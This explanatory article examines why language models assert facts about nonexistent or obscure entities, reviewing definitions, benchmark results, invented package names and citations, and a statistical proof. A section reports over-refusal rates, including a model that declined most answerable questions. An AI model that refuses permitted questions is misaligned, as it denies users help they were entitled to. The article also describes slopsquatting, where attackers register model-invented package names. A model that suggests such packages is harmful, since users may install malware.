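# Why language models assert facts about entities they have no grounded basis for

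## What counts as an assertion without a basis?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes describe people, papers, diseases or events that do not exist, or invent details about ones that do. Researchers call this hallucination, though it has little in common with human hallucination. Invented dates, titles and places usually appear in the same prose as supported ones, with no sign of doubt, so the errors are hard to catch. In medicine or law, they can do real harm. The problem also relates to an old question in the philosophy of language about what connects a word to the thing it stands for.

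### How a language model produces a sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how the model is trained. The program turns each token of a passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and uses these vectors to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure compares this prediction with the token that actually followed and adjusts the model's parameters a little, so that this token becomes more probable in that context and the others less probable. The parameters, or weights, are the numerical strengths of the connections inside the network. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has more than a hundred billion of them.

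The model writes by picking a token according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and computing again. The computation always yields a next token. An unfamiliar name does not stop it, because the name is split into familiar pieces. The choice of token usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers on different attempts.

A model with only this training is a base model, which just continues text. Developers then use post-training, a later round of examples and rewards, to turn it into an assistant that answers questions and sometimes declines to.

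The facts in a model's answer can come from its weights or its context. The weights hold a trace of what the training text contained, but no list of facts and sources that a reader could inspect. The context is the text the model is given when it answers, such as the question, a pasted article or a page from a search. The weights and the context can conflict. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering would accept it. So whether a sentence has a basis depends partly on which text counts as evidence.

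### Invented things, obscure things and invented details

The plainest case is a name with nothing behind it. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, built more than 60,000 such names and technical terms by machine. For events and places they cut real names into recurring patterns and more specific words, then recombined the pieces. "Methods in", a common pattern in conference titles, joined to "Intelligent Human" gave the conference "Methods in Intelligent Human". They searched for each candidate in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and academic papers, and threw out any that occurred even once. If a model gives a date or a city for Methods in Intelligent Human, nobody has to look anything up to know that the answer is invented. (The search is not quite proof. As Jung and Gonen acknowledge, the corpus may have missed some real things, and it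 stops in 2023.)

A model can also lack any information about a real entity. Suppose two local newspapers covered a village film festival, but neither was in the training text. The festival has a date and a place, so a question about them has a right answer, but the model has no evidence for it. Jung and Gonen collected real festivals, elections, accidents and medical terms that are nearly as obscure, with at most 15 matches in Dolma. Models may have trouble telling obscure names from invented ones, since hardly any text mentions either, and the rates at which models declined to answer about the two did tend to rise and fall together. "I don't know" is a fully accurate answer about the festival, but for the invented conference it is better to say that no such conference seems to exist.

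Then there is the familiar entity with an invented detail. Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, used himself as the example. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for his birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three models for the title of his dissertation, with these results:

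| Model | Title given | University and year given |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" | Carnegie Mellon, 2002 |
| DeepSeek (R1) | "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" | Harvard, 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" | MIT, 2007 |

All three titles and all three years are wrong; the dissertation dates from 2001. None of the models searched the web. These were models of May 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Each title is one a machine-learning theorist might have written, which suggests that the models had learned something true about Kalai. Because the invented titles fit what is true about him, readers are less likely to suspect them.

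A single answer can also mix sound and unsound parts, which need to be judged separately. Jung and Gonen asked for the location of the "Delta Air train crash", another of their made-up events. Google's Gemma 3 12B put it in North Tarrytown, New York. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B sensibly replied that no well-documented event of that name appeared to exist, but then said that a derailment near Atlanta's airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017.

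### Support and grounding

These failures are all usually called "ungrounded", a word with two different meanings. Engineers mostly use it to mean a lack of evidence. Kalai and colleagues, for instance, mention a common definition of hallucination as output "not grounded in the training data". Philosophers more often mean a lack of connection between a word and a thing. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five notions of grounding in the literature (referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic) and object that writers conflate them. They treat referential grounding, the link between a representation and what it refers to in the world, as the central one.

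Their discussion builds on a puzzle that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Suppose a learner knows no language and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. The learner can look up any string of characters, but will find only more characters. However long the learner keeps looking, it seems impossible to get from the characters to the things they are about.

A claim has support when evidence backs it, whether in the training text, in the context or from observation, while a word has grounding when it is connected to a thing. Suppose a colleague who has shared an office with Adam Kalai for years guesses that his birthday is 3 July. The name is well grounded when she uses it, but her claim has no support. The reverse happens when someone who reads no Chinese copies a sentence from a reliable Chinese encyclopaedia. The sentence has excellent support, but its words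 have no grounding for the copyist. A claim can also have support when a name in it has no referent, meaning nothing that the name refers to. For example, a search through trillions of tokens supports the statement that there is no conference called Methods in Intelligent Human.

So a lack of grounding alone could not explain the wrong birthdays. Even if "Kalai" in a model's output undoubtedly referred to Kalai, the model would still need evidence about the date.

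### What researchers have meant by hallucination

According to Liu and colleagues, the term "hallucination" was first used in machine translation, for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything in a summary that the original document did not support, even if it happened to be true. This led to a standard distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article says that a company missed its revenue forecast and the summary says that the company beat it. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that nobody can check against the source.

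Chatbots often answer without a source document, so the meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have changed. Kalai and colleagues use "intrinsic" for answers that contradict the user's prompt, as when DeepSeek-V3 was asked to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. They use "extrinsic" for answers that contradict the training data or external reality. A true statement may therefore be an extrinsic hallucination in the older literature, while in the newer literature any statement that contradicts the facts counts as one.

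If DeepSeek-V3 had guessed Kalai's real birthday by chance, its answer would be a hallucination if the term means an unsupported statement, but not if it means a false one. Kalai and colleagues note that if the training text contains no errors, every factual error is also unsupported. An unsupported statement can still be true, however. For explaining why models assert things without a basis, it seems best to call a confident, fluent statement a hallucination if it is either false or unsupported.

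Liu and colleagues try to fit the older definitions into one scheme. They argue that anyone who uses the word "hallucination" must state a reference world (what counts as true), a view (how much of that world the model can see) and a policy for conflicts between sources. Each claim in an answer is then true, false or unknown, and the answer counts as a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is false. The scheme resolves the Sherlock Holmes dispute, since the two sides have chosen different reference worlds.

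Liu and colleagues' scoring works less well for things that do not exist. In another of their examples, a model has a document stating that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital, but the model names a capital and gives a population of two million. They score the capital as false and the population as unknown, so the population figure alone would not count as a hallucination. Jung and Gonen's rule, which counts any information about a nonexistent thing as hallucination, seems better here, because a reader who believes the population figure is misled as badly as one who believes the capital.

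Some researchers would rather not use the word "hallucination". In one survey, about 40 per cent of respondents preferred "fabrication". Other researchers favour "confabulation", a clinical term for the false stories that some patients produce to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive.

### Confident error and the rephrasing test

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the word "hallucination" but narrowing its meaning. The team examined 91 papers on text models that had "hallucination" in their titles and appeared at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35 per cent defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 40 per cent counted any factual error, 21 per cent meant unfaithfulness to a given document, and 4 per cent meant inconsistency within an answer. In a small survey of 24 researchers who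 had been first authors on such papers, 23 thought that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only 4 said that their own work did so.

Kim and colleagues want to reserve the word for confident error, so that a model which says "I don't know" does not hallucinate. They then divide the errors by asking the same question again in other words, under varied instructions and with varied settings for the random choice of tokens, none of which adds any hint. Every question that a model fails in its original wording gets one of three labels:

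- semantic illusion, if some variant brings out the correct answer;
- expressed uncertainty, if no variant does, but at least one draws an admission of doubt;
- confabulation, if every variant draws a confident wrong answer.

A semantic illusion is thought to occur when a model has the relevant knowledge but fails to apply it, and a confabulation when the knowledge is missing or inaccessible. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychologists' work on a trick question about Moses. In tests on trivia questions with two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, 62 per cent of the failures were semantic illusions and 36 per cent were confabulations. The difference matters for correction, because methods that rely on signs of uncertainty repaired 29.5 per cent of the semantic illusions they flagged and 3.9 per cent of the confabulations.

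One correct answer among many attempts may reflect luck rather than knowledge. The full grid has 30 paraphrases, three instructions and five settings, or 450 combinations. A model that picked a birthday evenly at random each time would have about a 71 per cent chance of hitting the right day at least once, and its ignorance would then be misclassified as a semantic illusion. Luck probably does not explain most of the results, though. On the median semantic illusion, Gemma was right for 17 per cent of the paraphrases and Llama for 13 per cent, which is a lot for questions with many possible answers.

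The treatment of uncertainty is more troubling because the labels apply to questions, not to single answers. Under the definition, a confident falsehood doesn't count as a hallucination if the model answers "I don't know" to any other wording of the question, and an honest "I don't know" counts as a semantic illusion if another wording gets a correct answer. When Kim and colleagues added one instruction that invited the model to admit ignorance, the share of confabulations fell from 36 to 4 per cent and expressed uncertainty rose from 2 to 32 per cent, although the answers to the original wording had not changed.

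The test is also harder to apply to nonexistent entities, because it needs a correct answer to recover. Kalai has a birthday and the village festival took place somewhere, but the conference Methods in Intelligent Human does not exist, so no rewording can recover its city, and the correct response is to reject the question. Even if "there is no such conference" were entered as the right answer, a faithful paraphrase would have to keep the question's presupposition (what it takes for granted), so every rewording of "Where did it take place?" would still imply that it did. "Does this conference exist?" drops the presupposition, and Jung and Gonen found that models generally do better on questions of that form. But because it is a different question, answering it correctly would not count as a recovery under the rules of the test.

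## How often do models describe things that do not exist?

Published rates of invention run from about 2 per cent to about 95, even though inventions are easy to count because any description of a nonexistent entity is wrong. One reason for the range is that some tests put a false name in the prompt, while others count the false names that the model produces itself. *Importing Phantoms* (2025), a study of models that write code, calls the first kind of invention "induced" and the second "natural". If a user asks where the nonexistent conference Methods in Intelligent Human took place and the model names a city, the invention is induced. It is natural if the user asks for ten papers on a subject and the model lists five that nobody wrote.

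### When the question supplies the name

PhantomBench, which Jung and Gonen built by recombining real names, contains 62,411 invented names. Of these, 36,901 are terms from medicine, science and law, and 25,510 are entities such as festivals, elections and accidents. (The paper's text gives 25,890 entities, but the categories in its table add up to 25,510, which fits the total.) To make a term, a program split real words at common prefixes and suffixes and joined the pieces. "Enteric" and "macromolecule" gave "entermolecule", which then replaced a word in "nuclear chemistry" to give "entermolecule chemistry". Jung and Gonen searched the Dolma text collection for each candidate in four capitalization patterns.

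Several questions about each name asked whether the thing existed, what it was, when it appeared or happened, and where. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each answer as an abstention if it admitted ignorance, asked for context, or suggested that the user meant something else. Any other answer counted as a hallucination. Jung and Gonen compared Gemini's classifications of 120 answers with those of four human annotators and found that Gemini agreed with the annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the 21 models tested, so it classified its own answers too.

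Six fairly small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters) took the whole test. On average, they treated the made-up item as real in 16.2 per cent of answers when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4 per cent when asked what it meant, a question that assumes it exists. The models varied widely. Across all the questions, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated 7.3 per cent of the time, while Google's Gemma 3 12B did so 73.3 per cent of the time.

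The other models answered questions about smaller samples. For 1,200 of the invented entities, a selection of models gave these rates of hallucination, in per cent:

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.0 | 23.9 | 16.0 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 36.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
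| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |

Larger models did not reliably do better. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, the rates mostly fell as the models grew to 14 billion parameters, then rose sharply. When asked where an invented entity was, the 14-billion-parameter model named a place 16 per cent of the time and the 32-billion-parameter model 43 per cent.

Models that reason at length before answering did well on the direct question but poorly on the others. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, rarely said that an invented entity existed, but usually gave its location when asked for one. The reasoning itself seems unlikely to have caused the poor results, because a higher reasoning setting lowered the rate for "where" questions from 80 to 68 per cent. Developers also trained the reasoning models differently from the others, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

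Specialist training had mixed effects. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, hallucinated on 47 per cent of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90 per cent for the general model. But the medical model BioMistral hallucinated more often than its general counterpart (76 per cent against 67), and the legal model SaulLM much more often than its own (90 per cent against 64). Choosing a legal model for its knowledge of legal terms may therefore make hallucination more likely.

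The rates also miss some falsehoods in replies counted as abstentions. Qwen 3 8B's reply about the "Delta Air train crash", which rejected the crash and then described a different one, was not the only one of its kind. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions by hand and found that 23 made specific claims about something related. Of those 23, 11 contained something false or nonexistent, which is about one in six of all the abstentions they read, though the sample is small.

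Few users will ever ask about entermolecule chemistry. The test matters mainly if it predicts what models do with real but obscure things, and to some extent it does. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name. The rates for invented and rare real names had a correlation of 0.755, where 1 would be a perfect match; for invented and common names it was 0.322. If the link came only from some models being more timid than others, common names should have shown it nearly as strongly. Still, a correlation between abstention rates doesn't show that error rates match. An answer about an obscure festival may be right, while an answer about an invented one cannot be. (Why rare facts are harder to learn is a matter for the next section.)

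The results also need care because an invented phrase can still describe something real. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so a model that explains the phrase as a skin reaction to levamisole has arguably read it correctly, but the answer counts as a hallucination unless it hedges. The models also worked without web search, which many chatbots now use and which Jung and Gonen noticed often helps them abstain.

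### Models that refuse too much

A model that refused every question would get a perfect score on PhantomBench. The three core models that abstained most on invented names also abstained more than the others on common real ones, so some of their success may come from a general reluctance to answer.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, measured both sides of this with 13 models, most of them from 2024. They made 8,000 false names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by swapping words between real ones, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica". They also had language models brainstorm 1,950 names for businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, and dropped any that a web search found. Their questions took the thing's existence for granted. Separately, they asked 5,000 questions with answers in Wikipedia and counted how often each model declined.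 The percentages for five of the models were:

| Model | Accepted a recombined species or medicine | Accepted a brainstormed business, event or product | Declined a question with an answer in Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5 | 2.3 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 6.6 | 83.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5 | 13.4 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 18.7 | 4.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7 | 78.0 | 7.8 |

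Llama 3.1 8B, the most reliable of the core models in PhantomBench, declined more than four in five questions it should have been able to answer. GPT-4o almost always answered, and accepted two thirds of the nonexistent species and medicines. Claude 3 Sonnet was cautious about real things but not reliably cautious about nonexistent ones, although Bang and colleagues noticed that Claude models often hedged even when they accepted a nonexistent name.

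All 13 models accepted more of the recombined names than of the brainstormed ones, perhaps because Latin species names follow a strict pattern and thousands of obscure real ones look just like the fakes. A model's acceptance rate depends heavily on how the testers made the names.

### Software packages that nobody published

Programmers rely on packages of ready-made code, which they download from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Models that write code sometimes call for packages that don't exist, without anyone having suggested the name. An attacker can then register the name and fill the package with malicious code, which runs on the machine of anyone who follows the model's instructions. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

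The standard measurement is by Spracklen and colleagues, who collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that 5.2 per cent of the packages named by commercial models in that study did not exist, compared with 21.7 per cent for open models. Together, the models invented 205,474 different names. *PackMonitor* (2026) puts the study's overall rate at 19.7 per cent.

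Churilov put the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and the open model DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages each model named did not exist. DeepSeek's rate was 4.8 per cent, so the best open models seem to have caught up with the commercial ones, which have hardly improved since 2024. Weaker models still invent far more packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average rate of 24.7 per cent for Python across eight models, some with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

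All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of several companies. Attackers do not seem to have exploited this much. Only about 1 per cent of the invented names became real packages within six months. But at least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it, and someone registered another with malware after the experiment.

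It is easy to misjudge what exists, even with a public registry to consult. An earlier version of Churilov's paper listed 127 names shared by all five models, but 26 of them were correct code, because a Python program may refer to a package by a different name from the one in the registry. For example, programmers install "opencv-python" but write "import cv2". Checking against the live registries and fixing such mistakes cut every model's measured rate by about a fifth.

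### Invented references in the laboratory

Scholarly references offer the best measurements of how often models invent things in actual use, because published papers preserve the references and databases list most existing works. For *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) first asked 13 models for a total of 375,440 references in 40 fields of computer science, and received 331,809 in a usable form. Their software looked up each title in bibliographic databases and on the web, and rejected the 50.3 per cent for which it found nothing similar enough. The team checked 400 of the rejections by hand and found only 8 mistakes.

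DeepSeek V3.1 had the lowest share of invented references, at 14 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 had 22 per cent, GPT-5 51 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59 per cent and Tencent's Hunyuan A13B 95 per cent. The average across models also varied by subject, from 29 per cent for research on language processing to 80 per cent for digital libraries. Of the references dated 2000, 28 per cent were invented, compared with 99 per cent of those dated 2025. The 2025 figure is unsurprising, since the models' training data can have included few papers from that year.

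These rates are probably higher than a careful user would see. Each prompt asked for 10, 20 or 30 references, so a model that could recall only six suitable papers had to invent the rest or give fewer than requested. The prompt also included example papers, and Grok 4 seems to have built most of its references on artificial intelligence from pieces of those papers, which gave it a rate of 100 per cent in that field. Xu and colleagues therefore treat their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate for everyday use. Giving the models online search made no consistent difference.

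### Invented references in print

Far fewer invented references reach publication, presumably because most authors either don't use models this way or remove the worst results. Xu and colleagues also examined 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on machine learning and computer security. In 2025, 1.61 per cent of the papers contained at least one reference that was untraceable or seriously wrong, up from an average of 0.89 per cent over the previous five years. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) counted 20 papers with invented references at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2024 (0.28 per cent of papers) and 275 in 2025 (2.59 per cent).

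Two much larger audits cover science more broadly. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined preprint archives as well as PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles. Maxim Topaz and colleagues examined only PubMed Central, in a study in *The Lancet* that The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes. Both report a steep rise from the middle of 2024, but their totals are very far apart:

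| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Archives | arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and a tenth of recent PubMed Central papers | PubMed Central |
| References checked | 111 million | 97.1 million |
| What they counted | Rise in untraceable titles above the level before language models | Individual titles missing from four databases |
| Result | An estimated 146,932 in 2025 | 4,046, in 2,810 papers, from January 2023 to February 2026 |

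Including preprints explains only a little of this difference. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central alone had 8,140 invented references in August 2025, or 0.27 per cent of that month's references. That is twice as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years. At about 51 references a paper, Zhao's rate is equivalent to nearly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, while Topaz's team found 51 per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025.

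The choice of references to check probably accounts for much of the gap. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), Topaz's team started with 125.6 million references but verified only those with a DOI or a PubMed number, the standard identifiers for papers. A paper that does not exist has no identifier of its own, so an invented reference could enter the count only if it carried one anyway, perhaps one belonging to another paper. Many invented references were probably among the 28.5 million that the team left out.

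The two teams also counted differently: Topaz's team flagged particular references, while Zhao and colleagues estimated a total without judging any single reference. They measured how many titles their software failed to match before language models were widely used, took that as the normal level of typing errors and database gaps, and attributed the later excess to hallucination. They consider the result conservative because their matching allowed for misspelled titles. However, anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022 would also increase the excess. The figure for all of 2025 is also partly a projection, since it assumes that the trends up to August continued. The true number of invented references in PubMed Central may well lie between the two estimates.

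Neither audit shows what caused the rise. Zhao and colleagues found more untraceable references in arXiv fields whose abstracts showed more signs of machine-written prose (a correlation of 0.441), and in individual papers with stronger signs of it. But fields that adopt language models quickly may also differ in other ways. Topaz's team could not rule out changes in indexing or more activity by paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent papers. Untraceable references can also occur without a language model. Xu and colleagues found one in a 2022 USENIX Security paper, published before ChatGPT existed, which cited an article called "Heimdallr" that is not in the proceedings named in the citation. Given the timing and the laboratory results, language models are still the most plausible explanation for most of the increase.

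Even if models were responsible for all the nonexistent references in print, the audits would not measure how often models invent them, because the number in print also depends on how many authors ask models for references and how many check them. Journals miss many of the invented references that authors don't catch. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints into print and found that 85 per cent of the untraceable references remained in the published versions. Some nonexistent papers now have entries in Google Scholar because other papers cite them, which is making it harder to confirm that they don't exist.

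### The newest models

The newest commercial models tested in PhantomBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, date from 2025. AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, has figures for the leading models of late 2026. Its questions are about real things, so it measures how often models invent details, not how often they accept invented entities. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) credits high scorers with "strong embedded knowledge", meaning what a model can recall without looking it up, so the scores appear to be for models without search.

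*AA-Omniscience*, a test from Artificial Analysis, gives a model one point for each correct answer, deducts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. The net score runs from −100 to 100. The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right. A model with 60 right answers, 10 wrong and 30 declined has a hallucination rate of 25 per cent. When the test came out, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39 per cent and a hallucination rate of 81 per cent, so it was wrong on about half of all the questions. The hallucination rate is not very informative without the accuracy figure. In September 2026 the lowest rate on the test's web page was 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined nearly every question it could not answer correctly.

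Net scores have risen fast. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero, with Gemini 3 Pro first at 13. The top score was 33 in April 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44 in September (GPT-6 Astra). In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. By early November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent.

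Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 68 per cent of the questions right. Its net score implies that it got about 22 per cent wrong and left about 10 per cent unanswered or partly answered. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and its hallucination rate of 11 per cent imply that it got about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong, and left 37 per cent unanswered or partly answered. Fable therefore gave nearly five times as many wrong answers as Gemini, and it gave a wrong answer to about two-thirds of the questions it did not get right.

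## Why does learning from text produce invented facts?

Training on text produces invented facts even when every sentence in the text is true. Kalai and his co-authors have proved a lower limit on how often a base model that predicts text well will make false statements about facts too rare for it to have learned. The proof covers questions with a true answer, such as someone's birthday. It does not cover questions about conferences that never took place, so evidence on those has to come from experiments.

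### The pattern comes before the fact

For each token in the training text, the model receives a penalty, called the loss, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. The loss is zero if that probability was 1 and very large if it was close to 0.

Suppose a training sentence begins "Mia Holdner's birthday is", and the model has no information about her. If it gives all 365 dates the same probability, the loss is about 5.9 whichever date follows. If it puts 90 per cent on one date and divides the rest among the others, the average loss is about 8.2, because the favoured date is nearly always wrong. Expressing doubt by putting half the probability on "unknown" would also raise the loss, to about 6.6, if the text always gave a date. Training therefore pushes the model towards an even spread over the dates.

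The even spread of probability over the 365 dates is the correct prediction. Errors arise when the model writes, because the program has to pick one date and 364 of the 365 are false. The finished sentence reads "Mia Holdner's birthday is 9 May" and doesn't show that the date had a probability of 0.3 per cent. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Kalai look like draws from a similar spread, although that model had also been through post-training.

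*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) illustrates the conflict between predicting text well and stating only facts with a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful. But if a model uses the same probabilities to write sentences about what named people had for lunch, nearly all of them will be false.

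Models also learn the general pattern first. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model (44 million parameters) on biographies of made-up people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, including a birth date, a birthplace and an employer. Knowing five of the attributes did not help to work out the sixth. The team varied the wording of the biographies and tested the model on new wordings, so it could not succeed by repeating memorised sentences.

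The model learned in three stages. It quickly learned how common each birthplace or employer was in the whole population. Its performance then plateaued at the level of an ideal guesser who knows these frequencies but nothing about any individual. It began to connect particular people with their attributes only after this plateau. The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people in the data, probably because the model had to encounter the same person several times before the connection could become apparent.

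Early in training, the model's predictions depended more on the words that showed what kind of fact was coming, such as "is a native of", than on the person's name. Attention to the name grew during the plateau. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a fresh model the attention patterns of a fully trained one, the plateau disappeared. So for a while a model can write a well-formed biography with nothing specific to the person in it. For someone who appears only once or twice in the training text, the model may never get past this stage.

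### From judging statements to producing them

It is not obvious that good prediction has to lead to errors. If the training text is true, a model that copies random training documents never says anything false, and neither does a model that always answers "I don't know". But both are bad at predicting new text. Kalai and colleagues prove their result for models that predict well. Their proof compares producing true statements with the easier task of recognising them.

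They imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A language model can take this test without further training. Let E be the number of plausible falsehoods. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and invalid otherwise. The share of wrong labels is the misclassification rate. Kalai and colleagues show that, for any base model,

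error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where the error rate is how often the model produces a falsehood, V is the number of valid statements, and δ (delta) measures miscalibration.

The factor of two comes from considering the two kinds of wrong label separately. The first kind is a falsehood that the rule labels valid. Falsehoods make up half of the test, so each one makes up 1/(2E) of it. The rule accepts only statements that the model gives a probability above 1/E. The model therefore produces the accepted falsehoods at least twice as often as they occur in the test.

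Suppose the true statements that the rule rejects make up 30 per cent of true text, which is 15 per cent of the test. A calibrated model also puts 30 per cent of its probability on statements below the threshold. Very little of this can go to true statements, because there are only V of them and each gets at most 1/E. With 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, they can receive at most about 0.3 per cent. The other 29.7 per cent must go to falsehoods, which is again about twice the 15 per cent that the rule got wrong.

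This second step depends on δ being small. δ is the difference between the share of the model's probability that lies above the threshold and the share of true text that does. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training closes this gap. They consider multiplying the probability of every statement above the threshold by a number s, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. At s = 1, the loss changes with s at a rate of exactly δ. If δ is not zero, a small adjustment to s would therefore reduce the loss, and good training should already have made that adjustment.

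The requirement is also weak, which strengthens the theorem because it assumes so little. The two shares have to match only at one threshold, and even a model that gives every statement the same probability would meet it. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) makes the general point that calibration means little when checked over broad groups of statements, while checking finer groups requires the model's probabilities to be closer to the true frequencies everywhere.

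Some evidence suggests that base models meet the requirement. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions before post-training, its probabilities closely matched how often it was right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning. However, Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that choosing between A, B, C and D is not the same as composing free text.

### Counting the facts that appear once

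The inequality is not useful when true and false statements are easy to tell apart. Models rarely misspell words, for example, because spelling has patterns that they can learn. Birthdays have no pattern, so a model can only recognise the right one if the training text contained it. How often it can do this depends on how many of the birthdays that come up are missing from the training text.

Statisticians can estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen, using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the collection. The Good-Turing estimate is that the next butterfly has about a 20 per cent chance of belonging to a new species. The reasoning is that any of the 100 butterflies could have been the last one caught. That butterfly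 would have been a new species only if the collection held no others like it, which is true of 20 of the 100.

The counterpart for facts is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. Suppose eight of the ten birthday statements in a training set give Einstein's birthday, and the other two give those of two obscure people. The singleton rate is 2 in 10, or 20 per cent, although two of the three people appear only once. Kalai and colleagues refer loosely to 20 per cent of "birthday facts" in their introduction, but their definition divides by the number of training examples. The error rate in the theorem also gives more weight to questions that come up often, so a model that knows Einstein's birthday gets credit each time it is asked for it.

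The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a list and independently of all the other answers. "I don't know" also counts as valid. If a question never had an answer in the training text, the trained model can contain no information about that answer, and it would make no difference if someone drew the answer by lot after the training had finished. On such questions the labelling rule can do no better than a coin toss, so it is wrong half the time on average. Twice a half is one, which means that the error rate must be at least about the share of questions that the training text left unanswered. By the Good-Turing estimate, that is about the singleton rate. With allowances for chance, the result is that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

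error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

For birthdays E is 364, so the second term is only 0.0055. With a singleton rate of 0.2 and perfect calibration, the bound depends on the amount of training data:

| Training examples | Allowance for chance | Error rate is at least | A calibrated model exists with an error rate of at most |
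|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | −0.71 | 0.33 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 | 0.21 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.20 |

At 10,000 examples, the lower bound on the error rate is below zero, so it rules out no error rate. A model trained on so little data would still make mistakes, but the allowance for chance is too large for the proof to show it. At a hundred million examples, the model must be wrong at least 18 per cent of the time.

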